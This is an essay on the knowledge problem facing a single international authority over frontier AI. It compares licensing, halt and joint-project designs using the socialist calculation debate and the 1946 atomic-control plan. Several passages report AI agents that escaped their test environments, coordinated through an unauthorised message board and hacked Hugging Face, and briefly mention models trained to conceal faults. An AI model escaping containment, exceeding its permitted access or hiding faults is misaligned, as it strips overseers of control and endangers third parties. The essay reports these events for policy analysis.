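# The knowledge problem facing a single international authority over frontier AI

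## What a single authority would be and what it would need to know

A single international authority over frontier AI would be one body with the final say over the development of the most capable AI systems, whichever company or country builds them. No such body exists, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions, mostly because they doubt that competing companies and rival states will take enough care voluntarily. Any such authority would face the knowledge problem, an old objection to central control that the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous in the debate over planned economies. To decide well, a central authority has to obtain and use knowledge that other people hold, and some of that knowledge may never reach it.

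### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Developers train a current AI model by passing text, images and other data through it and gradually adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Training takes months on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives these figures and uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that are the largest yet by training computation and that may endanger national security. By that definition the frontier moves every year, so a rule that sets it at a fixed amount of computation goes out of date.

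Few organisations can pay for training on this scale. Belfield counted five to ten companies that international governance would have to focus on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones, and China is the other main centre. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, with only one to three companies in the world doing the work at many steps. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Proposals for a single authority rely heavily on scarce chips and power-hungry buildings being hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms became far more efficient, or if developers learned to spread one training run over many sites.

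The companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and one that slows down alone mostly loses its lead to the others. Some of their heads now say this themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help sketch out the details.

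### Three designs

Under a licensing authority, developers stay separate but need the body's approval to train or release a frontier model. The usual inspiration is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. In Belfield's proposal, national regulators would first require notice of each frontier training run, then a risk assessment, and eventually their advance approval. They would also control release, and could require more tests or safeguards if the test results were unsatisfactory. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify the national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. National regulators would still decide whether to approve each model, whereas a full licensing authority would make the final decision itself.

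In a joint project the body runs or commissions the only permitted frontier development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out one version, "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led project on the pattern of the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.)

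A halt agreement is the simplest of the three. States ban AI development beyond set limits, and the body enforces the ban. The limit is typically a compute threshold, which caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) anyone may use to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has drafted such an agreement.

Real proposals mix the designs. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to require licensing both before development and before release. He also asked for a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

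### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments are discussing an international institution more seriously than ever, but the two states that matter most have not agreed to one. A series of incidents helped prompt the discussion. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts this and notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that September's UN General Debate raised AI, up from five four years earlier.

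The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 21 September, is the nearest thing to a request for a single authority. Leaders from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed it, asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These functions fall far short of a power to license or to halt, and neither the United States nor China signed the call.

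Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities, and Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support and ways for states to evaluate models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Much of this is a request for better information flow. Both executives also asked the world to keep AI's power from concentrating in one company or country, which is hard to reconcile with a joint project, or at least with one led by a single state. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein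 and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure".

States have since agreed only to smaller measures. At a summit later that week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the summit as having no major breakthroughs. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris. Under the declaration, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and oversight belongs to "competent national authorities". The signatories also state that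 no single actor can manage all the risks alone, naming international organisations as well as states and companies.

The UN is divided about how far to go. In November, a General Assembly committee passed a Russian-introduced resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57 (Mills, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, 2026). On 23 November, the outgoing Secretary-General, António Guterres, called from a summit in Barbados for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He proposed that it include basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

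The UN already has two bodies devoted to AI, but neither can require a developer to disclose anything. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets up a scientific panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel synthesises existing research into one "non-prescriptive" report a year and can also issue shorter briefs. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year. Neither body covers military AI. The resolution gives neither body a right to test results, internal documents or access to a model. The Panel can still report what has come to light, as it did with the Hugging Face break-in. Stokel-Walker quotes Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, as saying that their mandates come up for review only in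 2027 or 2028. Oweke also points to the gap in expertise between the companies and the public bodies meant to check them, which a stronger mandate alone would not close. The Security Council could in principle bind states, but the United States and China each hold a veto.

### What the authority would have to know

If states created such a body, it would need to know, at a minimum, where the chips are, who controls them and whether they are running. Belfield describes one way to check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

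For many purposes that is too little. The authority may also have to know what a developer is training and how, including the size of the run, the data, the methods and the protection of the weights against theft. It may also need to know what the finished model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. Testers try to establish this through evaluations, which are structured trials of particular abilities.

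How a model fails is a separate matter from what it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were plainly capable. An overseer would have wanted to know beforehand that they would leave their test environment, and under what conditions.

The effects of releasing a model are even harder to know, because they depend on who gets hold of it. A developer may keep the weights and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. Publishing the weights also lets people remove the safeguards, a risk that the developers who signed the Paris Declaration acknowledge.

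Finally, the authority would need some idea of how much the world loses by delay. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular machine, newly discovered at Anthropic, that might be useful in gene therapy. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. An authority that refuses a licence or stops a project gives up benefits like these.

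The three designs need very different amounts of this knowledge.

| What the authority must know | Halt agreement | Licensing authority | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes, to rule out rival projects |
| What a developer is training, and how | Only the size of the run | Enough to judge an application | Enough to do the work |
| What a model can do | No | Yes | Yes |
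| How it fails | No | Enough to judge the developer's tests | Enough to find and repair the fault |
| What its release would cause | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the world loses by delay | No | For each refusal | For the whole field |

A halt requires the least knowledge because nearly all of the body's work is verification, i.e. checking that parties do what they agreed to do. Verification does not establish that what they do is safe. A developer can obey every rule of a licensing regime and still produce a dangerous model, so a licensing authority has to understand the models as well as check compliance. The column of noes slightly understates what a halt requires, though. The enforcing body can avoid judging where the limit should be only because someone else sets it, and whoever does so must have some view of what models near the limit can do and what would be lost under a ban, and must revisit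 that view as better algorithms get more out of the same computation.

A joint project faces the hardest knowledge problem. It needs a developer's working knowledge as well as a regulator's judgement. It also has no competitors trying the methods it passed over, so it would find it hard to tell what it had lost by its choices.

### Four reasons why knowledge may not reach the centre

Some knowledge is scattered among many people who each hold only a piece of it, such as knowledge of how safe models are in different languages. The UN's scientific panel reported in a November 2026 brief that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in a wide range of languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Speakers of these languages are best placed to notice dangerous answers in them, but most have no contact with the developer, let alone with an international body. Reporting channels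 and local testing can gather a good part of this knowledge, but they take time and some detail is lost.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. An engineer who has overseen many large training runs may be able to tell from fluctuations in an error curve that a run is about to go wrong, and roughly how far back to restart it, without being able to give anyone else a rule for doing so. A reporting duty would not give an authority this skill, even if the engineer answered every question honestly. The authority would have to hire the engineer or leave the decision to the engineer's company.

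A party may also withhold knowledge it could state, because it gains by keeping quiet or slanting the answer. Until shortly before Belfield wrote in 2024, governments learned of a new frontier model only when the company announced it publicly or chose to tell them in advance. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which is sensible if employees sometimes know of risks that their employers do not pass on. Inspection, penalties and rewards for candour can help an authority obtain withheld knowledge, but they cannot help it obtain the engineer's feel for a training run.

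Some of the knowledge an authority would need does not exist yet. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release, as Belfield points out. This is why regulators fall back on computation as a rough proxy for danger. Guterres made a similar point in Barbados, describing systems that behave in ways that "even their developers did not always anticipate". Even with every document, every engineer and complete honesty from all sides, neither the authority nor anyone else would have this knowledge. Somebody would have to find it out by experiment, which may itself be dangerous, or do without it. The six things an authority would need to know differ greatly in how much is already known. A chip's owner already knows where it is, so the risk is mainly that the owner conceals it, but at the time of the decision nobody knows most of what a new model's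 release would cause.

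## The case that no single authority could know enough

The case that no single authority could know enough comes from the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920. Economists argued over whether a planning board could run an economy once the state owned the factories, mines and railways. Critics of planning gave several reasons why it could not, and some apply to AI better than others.

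### Planning without prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which argued that planners would lack prices for anything used in production, even if they knew exactly which goods people wanted. Consumers could still trade with one another, and one cigar might exchange for five cigarettes. But the state would own every machine and every tonne of coal, so nobody would buy or sell them, and without sales there would be no prices.

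Mises asked how such planners would decide whether to build a railway. The line would make some freight cheaper, but it would use up iron, coal, machinery and labour that other projects could have used. A builder in a market economy adds these up in money and compares the total with the savings. The planners have only a list of physical quantities, and they cannot subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work. Engineering knowledge does not help them, as *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, a Cambridge volume that sides with Mises, illustrates with railway track made of platinum. Even if platinum were technically the better metal, its price would tell a builder to use steel. (The volume also rejects the more recent claim that AI has solved the planners' problem.)

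Some socialists proposed to count everything in hours of labour instead. Mises answered with two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. The second takes nine hours of direct work and one unit. The two goods are equal when counted in labour, although the first uses twice as much of a scarce material. Mises conceded that planners could manage in an economy where nothing ever changed, because they could keep to the pattern the market had left.

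The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known reply. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need a market in machines and materials to find them. A Central Planning Board would publish a list of prices, chosen at random if necessary, and managers would treat them as fixed. Each manager would produce at the lowest average cost and expand until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The Board would then watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust each price accordingly:

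new price = old price + k × (quantity demanded − quantity supplied)

Here k is a positive number that sets how sharply the Board reacts. Suppose managers order 12 million tonnes of steel at the listed price and the steelworks offer only 10 million. The Board raises the price, some users switch to other materials, and the steelworks expand. The Board repeats this step until the gap closes, and it never has to learn who wanted the steel or why. Three decades later, Lange acknowledged that he had simply assumed these adjustments would settle down. *The Scope of Analysis in the Socialist Calculation Debate* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports that early histories nevertheless credited Lange with proving the point, while later ones found that the model left out the entrepreneurs whose rivalry moves prices.

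Friedrich Hayek, who had taken up Mises's side of the debate, agreed that trial and error would work if conditions stayed constant. But conditions change daily, so it matters how quickly prices adjust. In *Socialist Calculation III* (Hayek, 1940), the Board can change a price only after the parties have reported, officials have checked the reports and everyone has received the new list. It also has to set one price for a whole class of goods, whatever their quality or location. Ships, buildings and heavy machinery hardly fall into classes, since firms make most of them to order. The Board would have to examine each contract separately, which Hayek expected to either cause endless delay or become a pure formality.

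One of Hayek's objections applies almost word for word to licensing. In a market, someone who believes in a cheaper method can try it at their own risk and undercut the established firms. Under the Board, the newcomer must first convince officials, and cannot use the method to prove that it works. Managers inside the system are constrained too, because their auditors must judge what they might have done as well as what they did. Managers therefore gain more from keeping records that justify their decisions than from being right, and they learn to avoid ventures that would look bad if they failed.

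Lange promised a reply for the autumn of 1940, but it came a quarter of a century later, as Kowalik (1987) recounts in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*. In 1945 Lange also gave up on a second edition of his book because his views had moved too far from it. Kowalik attributes this to Lange's move towards a mixed economy with a fully working market.

### Knowledge that stays where it is

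*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) then shifted the argument from prices to knowledge in general. It drew attention to facts that matter only in one place and for a short time, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. A shipper makes a living by knowing about such ships and filling them. A central office cannot do the same with statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the planner must somehow leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

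That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek argues that prices provide this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users of tin then use less and makers of substitutes produce more, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Hayek made one exception that defenders of a single authority can use. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command the best scientific knowledge available, although someone still has to choose them well.

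The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher. He used the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out in a crowd without being able to explain how, and summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier essay, *The Republic of Science* (1962), is more relevant to AI than arguments about steel prices because it deals with how research is organised. It compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that someone else's move has made possible. Polanyi argued that a group under a single director would achieve no more than the director could alone.

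In *Competition and Entrepreneurship* (1973), Israel Kirzner used the word "alertness" for the ability to notice an opportunity that everyone else has overlooked. People can decide how much to spend on a search only when they know what is missing, so they cannot budget for finding an opportunity they do not suspect exists. Kirzner thought that the prospect of profit makes people notice such opportunities and that officials have nothing comparable. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) applies a similar idea to planning, arguing that without private ownership and free entrepreneurship, the practical information that coordinates a society is never created, so the planner has nothing to collect.

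Hayek had reached much the same conclusion in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He argued that competition is useful where nobody knows the relevant facts, because it brings them out, just as a race is worth holding only if nobody knows the winner beforehand. Hayek admitted that this makes the theory impossible to test in the cases that matter, since measuring how much competition discovers would require a list of everything there was to discover. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not. Similarly, nobody could measure what a single authority over AI had failed to find out, so neither its critics nor its defenders could prove whether anything had been lost.

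### The argument applied to frontier AI

Put as premises, the case against a single authority over frontier AI runs as follows.

1. To steer AI development safely, a decision-maker needs to know how models fail and which safeguards work.
2. Much of this knowledge is scattered among the teams that train models, the testers who attack them to find weaknesses, the staff who protect the weights, and the businesses that put models to work.
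3. Some of it is tacit, so the people who have it cannot write it into a report.
4. Some of it does not exist yet, and will come to light only when rival developers try different approaches.
5. A single authority can act only on what reaches it, which will be late and simplified. By deciding for everyone, it also reduces the number of approaches that anyone tries.
6. Developers who decide separately use what they know to prevent the harms that the authority is meant to prevent.
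7. Therefore separate developers will steer more safely than a single authority would.

Safeguards are the clearest example of the fourth premise. One developer may train its models to follow written principles, another may use a second model to monitor the first, and a third may restrict the tools its models can use. If an authority picks one of these safeguards in 2027 and requires every developer to use it, nobody finds out how well the other two would have worked on the models of 2028.

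The conclusion does not follow without the sixth premise, which advocates usually leave unstated. An authority that knew much less than the developers could still decide better if the developers had reason to disregard what they knew.

Thierer (2023) was an early critic of a global AI regulator, writing for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, three months after the release of GPT-4. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he called control by a global regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". He thought it unlikely to work because he expected many states to refuse to give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He thought it unwise partly because rules that require approval in advance cut off what people learn by trial and error, and he pointed to histories of nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced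 aviation in which regulation had held back such learning. Even so, he accepted that precaution may be necessary for particular uses, such as automated policing with facial recognition, and that international agreements can help against some malicious uses.

Learning by trial and error requires errors that people can recover from, as they could from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. They might not recover from a pathogen designed with a model's help, so Thierer's argument is much weaker for risks of that kind.

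The International Center for Law & Economics makes a more openly Austrian version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026). The paper addresses American federal and state regulators and responds to an executive order on advanced AI from President Trump. It argues that regulators do not have the knowledge to determine "what AI should become". Drawing on the Virginia school of political economy, which studies politicians and officials as self-interested actors, it also predicts that politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control even if regulators did have that knowledge. An international body would be further from the developers than any American agency, so the argument about knowledge should apply to it at least as strongly. But deciding what AI should become is a planner's task, much larger than checking whether a company has protected its model weights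 against theft.

### Where the analogy weakens

A licensing authority or a body that enforced a halt would not have to compare every use of every resource, as Mises's planners did, because it would leave the markets for chips, electricity and engineers in place. Mises used this distinction to explain why the publicly owned enterprises of his time could function. They bought their supplies at market prices and copied improvements they saw in private firms. An AI authority of either kind would also operate within a market economy. It could look up what a training run costs and use a company's revenue to estimate roughly what a refused licence would cost that company.

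A joint project could rely only partly on the market. It would pay the going rate for electricity and salaries, but nobody else would be buying chips for frontier training or selling frontier models. It would also have no private rivals to copy improvements from. Mises's objection therefore applies to a joint project in a weakened form and hardly at all to the other two designs.

A licensing authority would also have far fewer decisions to make than Soviet planners did. The Soviet government set 22 million prices, according to a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, whereas the authority would deal with perhaps the five to ten companies that Belfield counted. The smaller number has limited benefit, because no two frontier models are alike, as with Hayek's ships and made-to-order machines, and a ruling on one may be a poor guide to the next. Examining each model properly would be slow, and an authority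 that kept pace with the developers might end up approving whatever they submitted.

Some knowledge about AI safety falls under the exception for scientific knowledge because it is general. If a training method teaches models to conceal their faults, it presumably does so in Beijing as well as in San Francisco. An expert body could hold such findings as well as any company could, and perhaps better, because it would see results from all of them. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek observed that science has time to prove its worth because it studies lasting regularities, while much of what markets reveal soon becomes outdated. Safety findings fall somewhere in between. They may hold for every model of one generation and fail for the next, so the experts would need a steady supply of new results from the people who build the models.

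### Harm that has no price

The sixth premise, that developers use what they know to prevent harm, is the weakest part of the argument. An example from Mises illustrates why. Someone calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through effects such as lost tourist traffic. Prices reflect what people buy and sell. Nobody buys or sells the safety of strangers from a developer's mistakes, so a company can make the world more dangerous without its accounts showing any loss.

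Competition therefore reveals some AI safety problems but not others. A customer whose files an AI agent has deleted will complain or go elsewhere, so developers compete to prevent this. If the same agent would also help a stranger attack a power grid, no customer has lost anything yet. A developer who spends six months investigating that risk earns nothing extra for it, and may lose customers to a rival in the meantime. Markets bring together knowledge about costs because people who misjudge costs lose money, but people who misjudge catastrophic risk may not lose any.

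Mises thought that people can weigh beauty, health and honour directly, without prices, and that a socialist state would have to do so just as Robinson Crusoe would. He did not say who should weigh them when one company's decision puts everybody at risk. A public body is an obvious candidate, and his argument about railways does not rule one out. It can decide how much danger a society will accept without knowing the cheapest way to stay within that limit.

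Defenders of markets reply that the law could put a price on the harm by making developers pay for the damage their models do. Developers would then buy insurance, and insurers would charge careless companies more. Insurers would also have a motive to find out who was careless, and they would see claims from many developers at once. This is a good answer for frequent, moderate harms. Premiums would put scattered knowledge to use in roughly the way the price of tin does in Hayek's example.

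The reply fails when the loss is larger than the company can pay. In an invented example, a developer worth $100 billion will earn an extra $1 billion if it skips six months of tests and releases a model now. Skipping the tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a court cannot take more than the company has, so the developer's own expected loss is one thousandth of $100 billion, or $100 million, and it releases the model. Raising legal damages makes no difference, because a loss of that size would already bankrupt the company.

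Compulsory insurance would only shift the problem to insurers, who could not pay $10 trillion either. Insurers also set premiums from records of past losses, and there are none for catastrophes that have not yet happened. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages to smaller, payable accidents when these reveal a risk of something far worse. A developer would then pay for a possible catastrophe in instalments, before it occurred. But a judge would have to estimate how probable the catastrophe had been, which neither developers nor regulators know. The scheme also depends on a dangerous model causing a smaller accident first.

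### Choosing directions and forbidding acts

When developers don't have to pay for the harm they cause strangers, they can't be assumed to use what they know to prevent it, but that doesn't make an authority any better informed. The knowledge needed to handle the worst risks can't be expected to exist already, either in the market or in a central office, so somebody has to produce it deliberately through tests and research. That research benefits from a variety of approaches even without a market. The scientists in Polanyi's essay respond to one another's results without prices to guide them, and their work still suffers if one director decides what everyone should try. An authority could prevent companies from releasing models as they please and still leave many teams free to pursue rival ideas about safety.

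The argument that survives is a much stronger objection to choosing research directions than to forbidding particular acts. To commit the whole field to one method of making models safe, an authority has to judge that method better than every alternative, including those nobody has tried. To forbid training models above a certain size, or publishing weights that would help someone build a biological weapon, it only has to judge that the act is too dangerous. It may judge wrongly, but researchers remain free to explore everything it has not forbidden, and what they find may expose the mistake.

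A joint project is the most exposed of the three designs to this objection. It could fund several competing teams, but it would still decide which to close, and a team it rejected could not continue at its own risk. Hayek raised the same objection to a planning board that distributes capital among supposedly competing managers. A licensing authority's exposure depends largely on what it asks of applicants. If they have to show that they will keep within stated limits, the authority needs to know about the limits. If they have to convince officials that their approach is the best available, they are in the position of the newcomer with the cheaper method.

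Prohibitions avoid only part of the problem. A ban on very large training runs also prevents experiments that might show how to make such runs safe, and by Kirzner's reasoning nobody would notice any discovery it had prevented. An authority must also recognise the act it forbids. Aguirre's proposed halt to recursive self-improvement is a hard case, because AI companies already use AI to write ordinary code, and an official would have to decide when this becomes one system building a better one. The company's engineers could probably tell sooner than an inspector, but their employer would have a strong interest in the answer they gave.

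## The case for an authority that does the dangerous work itself

In early 1946, a board of consultants to the US State Department faced the same difficulty with atomic energy. An inspector can easily miss what an engineer working at the plant would recognise, so the board proposed that the international authority employ the engineers and run the dangerous plants itself. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, led the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. They advised a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and their plan became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

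### Red lights

Atomic power and atomic bombs require much of the same work. Both involve mining and refining uranium, and both may involve running reactors that turn it into plutonium. The consultants rejected a treaty that would allow this work and forbid only the bombs. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), written for the US Congress, gives the reasons. Large numbers of inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and judge what each operator intended. Governments would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to start a secret programme.

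The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would own every useful uranium and thorium mine and run every plant able to make bomb material. Governments, universities and companies could do most other atomic work, such as running small research reactors on fuel leased from the Authority, which would first denature the fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb.

If only the Authority may mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, anyone else's mine or reactor is a "red light", whatever its stated purpose, so nobody has to judge intent. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* considered it far easier to detect "an operation that should not be going on at all" than to catch a lawful one breaking the rules. It acknowledged that camouflage or a remote site could hide a single operation. But a secret bomb programme would need many operations, and the report expected the whole effort to be too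 large to conceal.

Ownership would also let the Authority design its own plants so that missing material would show up in the accounts, whereas an inspector has to take each plant as its builders left it. The Authority might even leave a deposit unmined because the ore would be too hard to track.

### Police who fall behind

The consultants also argued that a body that did only police work would very soon "not know enough" to recognise new dangers or new ways round the rules. They gave the example of the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated out the explosive form of uranium. These plants were so large and used so much electricity that a rival plant of the same kind would be easy to spot. But no law of nature required separation plants to be that large, and police who looked only for huge buildings would miss a small one. Gas centrifuges later made such plants much smaller.

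The Authority would do its own research, even on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if the line between safe and dangerous work had moved. The consultants doubted that a body that only inspected and forbade could attract able scientists or keep them for long. Some of the Authority's staff would do both research and inspection. An engineer who visited a national power plant to give technical advice would learn more about it than someone sent to look for violations.

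Having the authority do the dangerous work itself was partly an answer to the problem of tacit knowledge, twenty years before Polanyi's book. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946), the consultants wrote that American bomb-makers had know-how "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". Disclosing theory would not give other countries that know-how, they argued, and the Authority would need practical as well as theoretical knowledge in each field it entered. Acheson's committee agreed with the general approach, and in its covering letter preferred an agency with "affirmative powers and functions" to one with "merely police-like powers".

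The argument about red lights also applies to a complete ban, because if nobody may mine uranium, every mine is a violation. Supporters of a halt agreement for AI can therefore use the same reasoning. Only the argument about competence requires the authority to do the dangerous work itself. It counts against a halt, because enforcers with no frontier research of their own might not notice that a new method had made their limit obsolete.

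Oppenheimer explained the agency's research role in testimony to a UN committee on 29 April 1947. *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947) proposed about half a dozen large laboratories, which might at their height employ a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists. He could not trust a security system that left open any question that an experiment could settle. His example was getting energy from hydrogen, as the sun does, for which people regularly proposed schemes. All the schemes he had heard were unsound, but nothing in physics ruled the idea out (the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952), so he argued that the agency had to be free to explore it.

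He wanted a monopoly much narrower than the research programme. It covered atomic explosives, reactor work that used large amounts of potentially explosive material, and possibly the use of radioactive waste as a poison. Even on explosives, he saw little point in forbidding people to think, and would have banned only work that needed significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because a competent agency would know where the fuel was.

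Oppenheimer also wanted complete openness between the agency's laboratories and all others. But he warned that openness takes effort, because "it is very hard to give away a secret". Telling someone is not enough; they have to be taught, week after week.

### What became of the plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He had added punishments for violators and wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons, with existing bombs to be destroyed within three months and a system of control to follow. The United States, the only country with bombs, wanted working controls before it gave them up, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto.

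In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By May 1948 the Commission had declared a stalemate. The talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test. Wu faults American officials for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union would require.

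So nobody found out whether such an authority would have stayed competent or attracted good scientists. The IAEA relies instead on the kind of inspection that the consultants thought inadequate, according to a history of the report by Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge.

### The same arguments for AI

A joint project is the AI counterpart of the Atomic Development Authority. If only the project may train frontier models, any other training run of that size breaks the rules, whatever its purpose. But a large data centre outside the project would be a less clear warning sign than uranium work outside the Authority would have been, because companies also use large data centres to run existing models for their customers. Unless the project owned every large data centre, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

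The argument about competence carries over better, because the engineer with a feel for training runs would work for the authority. The authority would also see failed experiments and awkward test results that companies now keep to themselves.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for pooling expertise in this way in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He calls the project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. At present, the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable models. Companies also do not generally give competitors special access to look for weaknesses in their models, although some of the people best able to find them work for those competitors. Brundage observes that one company's published results quite often surprise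 the others, which suggests that each knows things the others do not.

A project far ahead of everyone else could also stop to investigate a fault without losing its lead. This would remove one of the main reasons companies disregard what they know about risk. Brundage adds that with a large enough lead, a small rival could not catch up even if it ignored safety altogether. These arguments assume that the project is far ahead, but one that left out China would still have a rival to stay ahead of.

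Oppenheimer's openness would be hard to copy with AI. He could let knowledge spread because nobody could build a bomb without nuclear fuel, which the agency would control. A model's weights are a file, so a thief who copies them has the finished product, though running it still takes chips. Brundage therefore puts security first and suggests trying a system in which each part of the staff knows only some of the project's technical secrets, so that one leak would reveal little. He concedes that too much of this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Dividing the secrets would also scatter knowledge within an organisation meant to bring it together.

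### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most concrete recent design, "Intelsat for AGI", and includes a draft treaty. Forethought had already argued in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat, the satellite consortium, was a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people would use AGI mainly for commerce. The 2026 paper describes its proposal as tentative and says many of its details are probably wrong.

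The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that this would make China more likely to join.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and of the votes, and the other founders would together hold 15%. The project would reserve another 10% for countries in good standing, including non-members that agree not to train frontier models, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company gets the development contract, what limits to place on the models'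 values, and when to release a model.

The United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. Companies could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the countries' votes counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds without any other country. It would then need only the founders' agreement, a condition the draft treaty leaves out. The proposal has other safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights if this proves technically possible.

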